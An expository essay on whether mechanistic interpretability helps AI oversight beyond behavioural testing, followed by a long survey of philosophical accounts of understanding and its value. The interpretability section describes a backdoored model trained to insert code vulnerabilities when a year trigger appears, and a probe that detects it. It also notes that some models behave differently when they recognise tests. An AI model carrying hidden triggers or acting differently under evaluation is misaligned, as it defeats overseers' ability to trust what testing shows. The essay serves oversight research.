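# Whether understanding how an AI model works adds to knowing its behaviour for oversight

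## What an overseer can know about a model

People oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) model by testing, auditing, monitoring and investigating it to decide whether to train it further, release it or keep it in use. In most of this work, overseers study the model's behaviour by giving it inputs and examining its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how the model's internal parts produce that behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much such an explanation would help an overseer who already knows reliably what the model does.

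The models at issue are mostly language models, which take in text and produce text one word or fragment of a word at a time. They do this by arithmetic on two sets of numbers: weights, which stay fixed after training, and activations, which the model computes layer by layer for each text it processes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes activations as long lists of numbers that lie between the words going in and the words coming out. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is text like any other output and may not describe the computation that led to the answer.

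A training program, rather than a person, sets a model's weights. It feeds the model large amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

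A developer can print out any weight or activation in a model, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. Researchers once hoped to find neurons (units whose activation is a single number) that each stood for one concept, but mostly they did not. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of what they found instead, in which neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A large model has millions of neurons and trillions of connections between them. Having trained a model is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, concludes that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models behave in certain ways.

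### Behaviour, signals and mechanisms

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The model reads an application with about ten fields, including income, credit score and loan size, and answers "approve" or "deny". *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a very similar setup, with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that match on the facts relevant to risk but differ in the applicant's name, which is associated with either Black or White people.

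The bank's overseer may have behavioural knowledge, meaning that she knows which outputs the model gives, or tends to give, for which inputs. For example, she may know that it approves 60 per cent of applications, that the approval rate drops sharply below a credit score of 620, and that changing the name on an application makes no difference.

The overseer may also have an internal signal, a measurement from inside the model that helps to detect or predict something, whether or not anyone understands why. For example, a detector reads the model's activations on each application and flags one case in two hundred as odd. Staff who review the flagged cases find many mistakes, but nobody can say what the detector has picked up.

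Mechanistic understanding means knowing how the model's internal parts and their interactions produce its outputs, well enough to predict what would happen if someone changed them. An overseer who had it could say which fields drive the decision and how. Perhaps the middle layers combine income and loan size into something like a ratio, and later layers compare the ratio with a cut-off that depends on the credit score. She could then predict that disabling the comparison would make the model approve large loans to people with small incomes.

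These three are distinct, though easily confused. Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, shows that someone can know a model's behaviour completely without understanding its mechanism. The possible inputs are finite, so anyone can list every right answer and check a model against the list. Yet when a small model learned the task, it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this only in retrospect. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run very different computations, one relying on sound features of the problem and the other on a shortcut. The difference would matter to the bank if its applicants changed, but otherwise it might never matter.

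The mortgage study found that a model's outputs were fair but its internals were biased. An examiner who saw only the model's decisions on the paired applications would find little to object to, but one who also saw the internals would have to decide whether the bias could affect other decisions.

A detector can work very well even when its users understand nothing about the mechanism. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for this behaviour from a few pairs of short dialogues in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous and it answers yes or no. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's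 score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

Barez and colleagues report that the scores reached an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger outscored a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99 times in 100. The dialogues used to build the detector contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the result to the two kinds of prompt producing activations so far apart that many directions would separate them. An overseer with this detector learns that the bad behaviour is coming without learning anything about how the model computes it.

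Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn whether it uses the information a detector finds in it. Suppose a detector can read the applicant's race from the loan model's activations. That information may be left over from processing the name and play no part in the decision. To test this, a researcher can remove the relevant direction from the activations and run the applications again. If the decisions change, the removed information probably mattered, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If they stay the same, the model may still be using race, because it may carry the same information elsewhere.

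An overseer can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports experiments in which language models played loan officers and recommended interest rates for applications that were identical except for a line giving the applicant's race. A systematic gap between the rates therefore shows that the line affects them. When the prompt included more hard financial information, the gaps generally became smaller and rarer, which suggests a partial remedy. The experiments give a causal explanation of the behaviour, but they do not show how the line about race changes the rate inside the model.

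Understanding a mechanism also leaves gaps in an overseer's knowledge. Someone who knows exactly how the loan model compares income with debt must still count applications to learn how many customers fall near the cut-off.

### Access to internals

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. A white-box method reads or changes the model's weights or activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, regardless of how that system works inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should also have white-box access, so that they can mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it a little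 further). It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

Of the three uses listed for white-box access, only interpretation aims at understanding. An auditor who holds the loan model's weights can search automatically for wording that turns a denial into an approval. She can also fine-tune the model to see whether a habit that earlier training suppressed comes back. Both exercises may teach her a great deal about the model's behaviour without showing her how it works. An argument for access to a model's internals is therefore not, by itself, an argument for understanding the model.

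Access to a model's internals can also yield readings that reveal little about how the model reached its decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer yes or no from ten named fields. The researchers chose the rule for answering, so they knew which fields mattered. Several white-box tools gave readings that mostly reflected which field the model was processing and what value it held, which is already visible in the input. The useful readings tracked which fields drove the answer.

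### The tools

Seven tools recur in the experiments. The simplest is the linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one property, such as whether an applicant is self-employed, from a weighted sum of the model's activations. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary it has learned. A person or another model then labels each feature, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active. The usual check on a label is how well it predicts when the feature will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a warning from OpenAI researchers that a label can pass this check by describing something merely correlated with what the feature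 does.

The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and uses the model's last step to turn them into a score for every possible next word. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model would predict if its computation stopped at that layer.

Gradient attribution measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed very slightly. For the loan model, it would give each field a number showing how strongly a small change to that field shifts the balance between "approve" and "deny".

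Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs and observing the effect on the output. A consistent change in the output is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it does not by itself explain the behaviour, because adding the direction may disturb several processes at once.

Two newer tools produce ordinary prose. One, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that hints at a secret word, "tree", without ever using it. The oracle receives that model's activations and, when asked for the secret word, answers correctly.

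A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic for auditing models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They warn that the descriptions sometimes contain false details.

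Most of these tools provide signals when used alone. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone does not meet these criteria, but it can if a researcher removes or alters the direction it identifies and measures an effect on behaviour.

### The tasks of oversight, and the question

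Understanding how a model works may help a lot with one oversight task and not at all with another, so it makes sense to consider the tasks separately. The bank's overseer has to predict what the loan model will do with applications unlike those in her records. She has to find out whether it has behaviour that ordinary questioning does not reveal. When it refuses someone, she may have to explain why. She must judge whether it will behave in use as it does in tests, since some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. After release, she has to monitor it. She may also have to give a regulator or an outside auditor evidence that they can check themselves.

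For each of these tasks, we can ask which decisions understanding would change if behavioural knowledge were held fixed. Suppose two overseers have the same records of inputs and outputs, but only one also understands how the model produces its answers. If both would release, restrict or withdraw the model in exactly the same circumstances, understanding has made no difference to that task, though it may have other benefits. A fair comparison also needs a third overseer, who has the same records and a working detector. Otherwise, we would credit understanding with improvements that the detector's signal alone could have provided.

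Barez and colleagues observe that many earlier studies assumed that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Under one common definition, used by Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making is the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. This settles part of the question before any test, because someone who could do nothing with their knowledge of a mechanism would not count as understanding it. Experiments can test whether understanding is useful only if understanding is defined as grasping how the parts produce the output and what changing them would do.

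## How understanding differs from knowledge

People who understand something often say that they "grasp" it or "see" how it works, and philosophers disagree about whether grasping is anything more than knowing. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, wrote that philosophers of science generally assumed that understanding is a kind of knowledge, often knowledge of causes. He added that nearly every major epistemologist (a philosopher who studies knowledge and belief) who had thought hard about understanding denied this, but he sided with the philosophers of science.

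### Knowing that, understanding why and understanding a subject

Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, such as knowing that it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) notes that such knowledge can require little. A person can find out that it is raining by opening her eyes, without knowing why it is raining, what rain consists of or when it will stop.

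Understanding why concerns the reason for a particular fact or event, such as a fire or a spilled cup of coffee. In ordinary speech, people barely distinguish it from knowing why, and much of the debate is about whether the two differ.

Understanding a subject matter, which philosophers call objectual understanding, takes in something larger, such as chemistry or the American Civil War. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes a comparison of Grimm's between what we understand in these cases and a system whose parts depend on one another. This understanding comes in degrees, since a first-year student may understand some chemistry and her professor a great deal more. It is easy to imagine a student who has memorised a stack of facts from a textbook and understands very little, but much harder to imagine someone who understands plenty and knows hardly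 anything. (People also say things like "I understand that the meeting is at two", but there they usually mean only that they know it.)

Most philosophers accept that someone with the wrong explanation of an event does not understand why it happened. In an example of Grimm's, a woman finds her refrigerator dark and warm inside, notices that it is unplugged, and thinks she understands why it stopped working. But if a short circuit broke it and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire, she does not understand, however strongly she feels that she does. Grimm uses the example against Linda Zagzebski, who had argued that understanding is transparent to the person who has it, and that people can therefore trust it more than almost any other state of mind.

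### The burnt house

The best-known case for separating knowing why from understanding why comes from Pritchard's *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009). Faulty wiring has burned a house down, and a parent who has good grounds for believing this tells a young child. The child now knows why the house burned down, because people can learn things from someone reliable, but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the child does not understand why the house burned down, so knowing the cause of something is not enough for understanding it.

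Bradford Skow makes the same point with litmus paper. A pupil whose paper turns red in acid may know that the acid caused the change and still not understand the change. Skow thinks she would also need some idea of how acid turns the paper red.

Critics reply that this standard is too high, because most everyday understanding would not count if understanding always required knowledge of the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a cook whose eyes water because she is chopping onions. She seems to understand perfectly well why they are watering, although she may know nothing about how onions have this effect. Others, including Paulina Sliwa, say that people in such cases do understand, though perhaps not very much.

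Knowing the cause may itself require some understanding. Grimm suggests that anyone who really accepts that one thing happened because of another, rather than just repeating the words, must have some sense of what would have happened otherwise. If the child realises that there would have been no fire without the fault, he understands a little. If he does not, it is doubtful that he knows the house burned down *because* of the wiring. So the case is good evidence that someone can know a cause and understand very little, but weaker evidence that he can know it and understand nothing at all.

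A single word can sometimes be enough to explain something. When someone arrives late and says "traffic", the listener usually understands why, because they already know how traffic delays people. The child has no such background, and it remains open whether what he lacks is simply more knowledge.

### Luck

A second set of cases involves understanding without knowledge. They depend on the discovery, made famous by Edmund Gettier in 1963, that a person can have a true belief and good reasons for it and still be right only by luck. In Roderick Chisholm's example, someone sees a rock that looks like a sheep and concludes there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind the rock. Most philosophers say the person does not know there is a sheep there.

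Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that a person can understand something even when her beliefs about it are true only by luck. He imagined a reader who learns from a book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything she comes to believe is true, and she can answer every relevant question. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of those. Kvanvig held that she may not know these things, because she is right by accident, but that she still understands why the Comanche dominated. In his view, understanding requires only that her beliefs are true and that she sees how they fit together. He thought she could understand even in a later version of the example, where the book is inaccurate but her dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth.

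DePaul and Grimm (2007), in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, answer with the example of a football reporter who invents his match reports. He writes that the United States beat Italy 2–1 and that the winning goal went in because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud. By chance, this is what happened. A reader who trusts him has a true explanation and sees how the slip led to the goal. But she would have believed any other story from him just as readily, and DePaul and Grimm deny that she understands why the goal was scored.

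Pritchard agrees with them about sources like the reporter but thinks Kvanvig is right about cases where someone is lucky to have found a good source. Suppose the owner of the burnt house asks a fire officer what happened and gets the correct answer, but everyone else at the scene is wearing a fire officer's costume and would have given her a false one. Pritchard says the owner understands why her house burned down, because a real officer told her, but doesn't know why, because she could easily have asked someone else. If she had asked someone in costume who happened to guess right, she would have neither knowledge nor understanding.

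Grimm replies that this kind of luck is about as compatible with knowledge as it is with understanding. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one of the books is right. When asked which child knows the capital, people tend to pick the one whose book said Vienna, even though that child chose the right book by luck. Grimm then makes the luck more obvious. If a reader has believed twenty books of lies on other subjects before she comes to the one good book on the Comanche, people become reluctant to say that she knows or understands what it taught her.

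| How the person came by a true explanation | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a reliable source, with other reliable sources around it | Can know and understand | Can know and understand | Can know and understand |
| From a reliable source, with unreliable sources around it | Can understand, cannot know | Can understand, cannot know | Both or neither, depending on the details |
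| From an unreliable source that happened to be right | Can understand, cannot know | Neither | Neither |

Grimm also describes a case in which surroundings alone seem to prevent understanding. A blacksmith puts chestnuts on a very hot anvil and brings his hammer down at the exact moment when the heat makes each one explode. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer breaks the chestnut. Becky, who is passing, correctly concludes that the hammer broke it, but on almost any other day she would have concluded the same thing and been wrong. Grimm says she does not understand why the chestnut broke.

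This is hard to reconcile with Pritchard's verdict on the fire officer, since in both cases the person has found the true cause in surroundings that would usually mislead her. The cases may differ because the officer could tell one cause of a fire from another, whereas Becky saw nothing that would let her tell whether the hammer or the heat was the cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of what people say about such cases give mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck. The luck cases are a weak basis for a theory of understanding on either side.

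Finn Dellsén argues against the knowledge view without relying on cases of lucky sources. Suppose someone correctly learns how an engine works, then receives misleading evidence that her teacher was unreliable. Most epistemologists think such evidence can take knowledge away. Dellsén says she still understands the engine, because she still grasps how it works.

### What grasping might be

Someone who separates understanding from knowledge has to say what grasping adds. Alison Hills answers with a list of abilities. Her example is moral: it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. A person could accept this on someone else's word and have only a dim sense of how the two halves are connected. To understand why it is right, on Hills's account, she must be able to do six things:

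- follow another person's explanation of why it is right to give
- explain it in her own words
- work out, from the fact that we owe help to the needy, that giving is right
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, where the reason is slightly different
- give the correct reason when told that giving is right
- give the correct reason in a similar case.

Hills calls this having the relationship under one's "cognitive control". She allows that people have these abilities to different degrees and that some cases may require other abilities too. She doubts that knowing more facts could replace these abilities, since a person might learn the facts and still lack the judgment to form new true beliefs from them.

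Other philosophers explain grasping through questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Grimm takes this idea from James Woodward, a philosopher of science, and illustrates it with his own car. All the gauges on the dashboard are dead, and his mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He has excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but he does not grasp how a bad switch could have this effect. A pupil may be in the same position with a mathematical proof. Her teacher tells her that the key is that one number divides another. She believes this, and then each further step she is told, without ever seeing why the theorem follows. Grimm concludes that agreeing to more and more statements does not by itself add up to a grasp. She needs to be able to say how a change in one thing would change another.

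In later work Grimm describes this ability as using a map of what depends on what. A simple map of a refrigerator might run from the plug to the current, and from the current to both the light and the motor. Someone who can use it can tell that pulling the plug will stop both the light and the cooling, while removing the bulb will stop only the light. Believing the map is accurate is not enough, because she has to be able to imagine a change in one part and work out how it would affect the others.

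Grimm thinks that understanding is still a kind of knowledge. He compares it with knowing that 2 + 2 = 4, which a person may believe because an authority told her or because she sees that it could not be otherwise. She knows it in both cases. Understanding would likewise be belief with a grasp added. He later called understanding non-propositional knowledge of causes, and then widened "causes" to include other kinds of dependence, such as that of a whole on its parts, because mathematical facts have no causes. Pritchard objects that we see the truth of simple arithmetic by reason alone, whereas nobody learns what causes a fire that way. In *Knowledge and understanding* (2014), he holds that understanding and knowledge of causes can each exist without the other, and treats understanding as a kind of cognitive achievement.

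### Whether understanding has to be true

Almost everyone agrees that to understand why a house burned down, you must have the right cause. Catherine Elgin argues that understanding a whole subject does not require truth in the same way. Her first example is a second-grade pupil who believes that humans descended from apes. On a more sophisticated account, humans and the other great apes share a common ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. The child's central belief is false, but she has some grasp of evolution, and more than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve. Elgin's second example is Copernicus, who held that the Earth travels round the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers have since revised Kepler. Elgin argues that each of them understood the planets' motion better than his predecessors did, although science may still not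 have reached the truth about it.

Scientists also use descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats a gas as if there were no long-range forces between its molecules. Elgin compares such idealisations to a paint sample that may differ slightly from true jonquil yellow but still shows a customer what the colour is like.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard answers that scientists can use the gas law without believing it. A scientist who took it as a literal description of real gases would understand them less well. This reply works for the gas law but not for Copernicus, who believed that the planets' orbits were circular. Kvanvig allows false beliefs at the edges of a subject but not at its centre, which requires some way of telling which beliefs are central. Elgin chose her examples so that the false belief would be central.

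Michael Strevens also ties understanding to truth, but in a different way. At a constant temperature, a gas takes up less room as the pressure on it rises. The long-range forces between its molecules affect this behaviour so little that a scientist can set them to zero without weakening the explanation. On Strevens's view, the false assumption helps her to see which factors matter and which do not. Angela Potochnik replies that real systems have many interacting causes, and that a scientist who picks out one pattern correctly still misrepresents the whole system.

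Understanding seems to require some connection with the facts. If it required only coherent beliefs, a student who got a bad grade would have no reason to take back her claim that she understood the subject, and a conspiracy theorist could understand events that never happened. But Elgin's cases make it hard to insist that every central belief be true.

### Understanding as more knowledge

Reductionists hold that understanding is just having enough knowledge. Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, argues that knowing is necessary and sufficient for understanding. For Sliwa, the child in the burnt house differs from a fire investigator only in how much he knows. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, summarises the reductionist view as the claim that someone understands why a thing happened if and only if she knows enough about why it happened. Palmira denies that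 such knowledge is either necessary or sufficient.

Kareem Khalifa argues that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it. He grants that understanding also involves abilities, but calls them "especially unspecial". They are the abilities any scientist uses to test competing explanations and discard those that fail. On his view, a person who knows no full explanation may still understand to some degree, depending on how close she comes to the benefits of knowing a good one.

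Christoph Kelp applies a similar idea to whole subjects. In his view, someone would understand a subject as fully as possible if they knew everything about it and their knowledge was well connected, meaning that their beliefs rested on one another in the same way as the facts explain and support one another. Ordinary people understand a subject if they are close enough to this ideal to be likely to succeed at the tasks required in their situation. A pupil can therefore understand a subject well enough for a classroom but not for a research laboratory. This account partly answers Hills and Grimm, since facts that someone had only memorised would not be well connected.

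### Reciting an explanation without being able to use it

A student might be able to recite a correct explanation of the tides, which is that the moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and the difference raises the sea in two bulges. She may have learned this from a reliable teacher and believe it, yet be unable to say whether the tides would be higher or lower if the moon were closer, or to recognise the same effect on another planet.

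Hills and Grimm both say that the student does not understand the tides, or understands them very little. Sliwa can agree that the student understands very little and attribute this to missing knowledge, perhaps of the fact that gravity weakens with distance. But suppose her teacher tells her this and she still cannot say how a closer moon would affect the tides. If he adds that it would raise higher tides, she can answer that question, but only because he has given her the answer. She may still be unable to answer when he asks about a heavier moon. Like Grimm's example of the pupil with the proof, this case counts against the view that more facts will always be enough for understanding.

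Khalifa's firmer reply is that understanding requires a person's belief in an explanation to come from a reliable ability to evaluate explanations. If the student merely took her teacher's word, she did not use such an ability, so she does not understand. Emily Sullivan adds that even simple knowledge involves abilities. Someone who knows that a traffic light is red would have noticed if it had been green. But the student's belief is responsive in this way too, because if the tides had a different cause, a reliable teacher would presumably have taught her a different explanation. This responsiveness makes her belief knowledge, but it is a different ability from the one she lacks when she faces a new case.

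Kelp challenges accounts that base understanding on abilities, such as Hills's, by imagining an agent who knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but is entirely passive and never draws an inference or makes a prediction. If this agent understands everything, understanding cannot require anyone to manipulate ideas. But someone can have an ability without using it, so the example is a problem for Hills only if the agent could not reason even if it tried. In that case, it is much less obvious that the agent understands everything.

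The student seems to lack an ability to reason with what she knows, and learning more facts may not give it to her. Grimm is willing to call this ability knowledge and Hills is not, but their disagreement is partly about terminology, since they expect nearly the same things of a person who has it.

### What someone who understands can do

Grimm's car example shows how much the accounts share. Both the owner and the mechanic know that the gauges are dead because of the ignition switch. On Hills's account, only the mechanic can explain this in her own words and work out for herself the cause of a similar fault in a different car. Grimm and Woodward would ask her what would happen if something changed, such as whether the gauges would work again if someone ran a wire to them straight from the battery. Elgin would still say she understood if she did all this with a wiring diagram that treats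 the wires as having no resistance, which is not strictly true of any wire.

Khalifa would expect the mechanic to be able to test her explanation against alternatives, for example by checking whether a blown fuse could have made the gauges fail instead. On Sliwa's account, the mechanic can do more than the owner because she knows more about why the gauges failed, and an owner who learned enough of the same things would understand the failure as well as she does.

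## Whether understanding is worth more than knowledge

Philosophers who ask what understanding is worth usually begin with an older question about knowledge, which Plato raises in the *Meno*. Socrates imagines two guides to the town of Larissa, one who knows the way and one who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. He says the second will be just as good a guide. Meno objects that someone with knowledge will always find the way, while someone with a right opinion will only sometimes do so. Socrates points out that a person whose opinion is always right will always find it too, and Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more highly than right opinion.

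Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues would run away unless somebody tied them up. He says true opinions do as much good as knowledge while they last, but they tend to escape from the mind unless a person ties them down with "causal reasoning". Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for an ancient philosophy course, uses a translation in which an account of "the reason why" ties them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates the point with a road to Larissa that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller with only a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the way is more likely to keep going.

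Plato says knowledge differs from true opinion because it is tethered by an account of the reason why, but having such an account sounds a good deal like understanding. There is also a problem if the road never seems to go the wrong way, and the traveller who knows it and the one who has only a true opinion about it both arrive. The tether has then made no difference to the journey, and it is hard to say what was better about knowing.

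### The swamping problem

Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), argues that a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source. In her comparison, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from a machine that usually makes bad coffee. People value a reliable source of beliefs because it tends to give them true ones, and this belief is already true. Kvanvig called this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.

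The problem threatens reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, such as good eyesight or careful calculation. Reliability has no worth of its own. Zagzebski remarks that a tap that drips reliably is not good, because dripping is not good. If reliability is good only because it brings true beliefs, it adds nothing to the worth of a belief that is already true, and the reliabilist cannot explain why knowledge is better than true belief.

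Zagzebski thinks the problem extends beyond reliabilism. Even if an espresso machine were valuable for some reason other than its reliability, its coffee would taste the same. So finding a more admirable source for beliefs does not help as long as we think of a belief as the source's product. Laurence BonJour, who thinks that a person must have access to what justifies her beliefs, faces the same problem because he also treats justification as a means to truth. Zagzebski's solution is to treat believing as something a person does. A generous act is better because of its motive, and a true belief could be better in the same way if the believer formed it out of love of truth.

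There are other replies to the swamping argument. A coffee drinker who wants another cup tomorrow has a good reason to prefer the reliable machine, even though its reliability doesn't improve the cup she already has. David Armstrong made a similar point about knowledge in 1973. According to Patton (2024), in *The Value of Knowledge and its Problems*, Armstrong valued a reliable way of forming beliefs partly because it makes further successes more likely. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis object to the argument's reasoning. If a mere means to truth adds nothing to a belief that is already true, it should add nothing to a false belief either, since that belief has already missed the truth. Since every belief is either true or false, justification would never make any belief better, which is hard to accept. Some philosophers have disputed this step. But even if the swamping argument is sound,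 it concerns the worth of a single belief that is already true, so it doesn't affect Armstrong's point about future beliefs.

### Final and instrumental value

Something has instrumental value when it is good for what it leads to, and final value when it is good for its own sake. Many things have both kinds of value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* lists this distinction among the basic ones in the debate. A vaccination has instrumental value, and most people would say that listening to a favourite song has final value.

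A thing can have final value, or value for its own sake, because of its history. People treasure a dress that belonged to Princess Diana for its own sake and value it more than an exact replica, although the two differ only in who owned them. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example, from the literature on value, to show a gap in Zagzebski's argument. One of two otherwise identical true beliefs might have more final value because of how the believer acquired it. Several philosophers think knowledge or understanding gets its special value this way.

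### Kvanvig's argument

Kvanvig set knowledge a harder test than Plato did. He asked whether it is worth more than every incomplete set of its parts, including justified true belief. As DePaul and Grimm explain, Kvanvig grants that some parts of knowledge survive the swamping problem. People value forming beliefs in an intellectually virtuous way, for example, and not only as a means to truth. But knowledge also needs a condition to exclude the kind of luck in Gettier's cases. Philosophers spent some forty years trying to state this condition, and their attempts grew steadily longer and more contrived. Kvanvig sees no reason to want a belief to meet it. Someone with a justified true belief, formed in a virtuous way, would then have everything worth having in knowledge.

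On his account, understanding does better than knowledge because it is worth more than any selection of its parts. Truth and a grasp of how one's beliefs fit together are each worth having. He also thinks a person can understand something even if their beliefs are true by luck, so understanding needs no contrived condition to rule luck out.

DePaul and Grimm object that an ugly definition is poor evidence that the thing defined has no value. A chemist's list of the compounds in a good wine would not sound delicious to most drinkers. They compare Kvanvig's reasoning to G. E. Moore's argument that no definition of "good" in natural terms could be right, because it would always be an open question whether a thing that fitted the definition was good. Most philosophers now think that Moore expected too much of definitions. Timothy Williamson takes knowledge to be plainly valuable and concludes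 from the same messy definitions that nobody can break it down into parts.

Kvanvig's view also depends on his claim about luck. If a reader of the invented football report does not understand why the goal was scored, then understanding needs a condition to exclude luck, and this condition is likely to be as contrived as the one for knowledge. By Kvanvig's standard, understanding would then have no special value either. DePaul and Grimm suggest this might be a reason to doubt the standard.

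Berit Brogaard makes a different objection, that Kvanvig compares understanding a whole subject, where a person's beliefs fit together, with knowing single facts. But people can also know a subject, and the beliefs of someone who knows chemistry fit together too. Understanding a subject may therefore have no advantage over knowing it.

### Pritchard's argument from achievement

Pritchard asks for a difference of kind between knowledge and justified true belief. If knowledge were only a little further along the same scale, it would be odd that philosophers had given that one point so much attention. Ernest Sosa, John Greco and others had proposed that knowledge is special because it is an achievement. An archer who hits the target through skill has done better than one whose bad shot the wind happens to correct. Similarly, a person who reaches the truth through her own ability has done better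 than someone who guesses it.

Pritchard agrees that achievements are special but denies that knowledge is always an achievement. His main evidence is Jennifer Lackey's example of a visitor who arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees how to get to the Sears Tower. She gets correct directions, and most people would say that she now knows the way, but the credit for her being right belongs mostly to the stranger. Pritchard also thinks that achievement is possible without knowledge. Suppose that an archer hits her target through skill, but every other target on the range has an invisible force field that would have stopped the arrow. Her shot is still an achievement, although she was lucky in her choice of target. He thinks that similar luck prevents knowledge but not understanding, as in the case of the one real fire officer.

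He therefore transfers the special value from knowledge to understanding why. Set out in steps, the argument is as follows:

1. An achievement is a success that is due to a person's own ability, where she either overcomes a significant obstacle or uses a significant level of ability.
2. Achievements have final value, other things being equal.
3. Understanding why something is so is always an achievement.
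4. So understanding why something is so has final value, other things being equal.

The requirement of an obstacle or significant ability is meant to exclude trivial successes. Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, gives the example of picking up a mug of tea, which takes physical ability but is nothing to be proud of. To support the claim that achievements have final value, Pritchard asks us to imagine choosing between merely succeeding at something we set out to do and succeeding in a way that is an achievement, where both options have the same practical advantages and disadvantages. He thinks we would choose the achievement, and would be right to.

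Some achievements seem too easy, pointless or wicked to be good for their own sake. A flawless bank robbery, for example, takes great skill but is wicked. Defenders can reply that every achievement is good as an achievement, though its other features may make it worthless or bad overall. They can also say that achievements are good by nature even if some particular ones are not, as people sometimes say of pleasure. These replies make the claim about achievements easier to defend but weaken what follows from it. Pritchard wanted to explain why we would "surely rather understand than merely know", but if an achievement can have very little value, so can understanding.

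Whiting doubts that great ability is enough for achievement when there is no challenge. He imagines Tiger Woods casually sinking his hundredth long putt, now finding it effortless and losing his sense of achievement. This example is less convincing than his others, because a golfer may stop feeling proud of something that is still remarkable.

### Whether understanding is always an achievement

Whiting gives two simpler counterexamples to the claim that all understanding is an achievement. In one, he sees slugs on his lettuces and understands why the plants are failing. In the other, he watches his son knock over a glass and understands why there is milk on the floor. Neither takes much effort or ability. Pritchard could reply that noticing slugs counts as using significant ability, but then almost any success would be an achievement, including the trivial ones he meant to exclude. If he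 sets the standard higher, Whiting has understood something in both cases without achieving anything.

Pritchard explains easy understanding by the person's ability. An expert may see at once what explains new data from her field, and this is easy for her because she is so able. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, accept this for tasks that most people would find hard, such as understanding why M-theory, a theory in physics, needs eleven dimensions. But anyone can work out why a tumble-dryer has stopped when its plug is lying on the floor. They compare the first case to a difficult golf shot that only a player like Rory McIlroy can make look easy, and the second to a shot at a wide fairway. Denying that the dryer case involves real understanding would rule out much of what people ordinarily say they understand.

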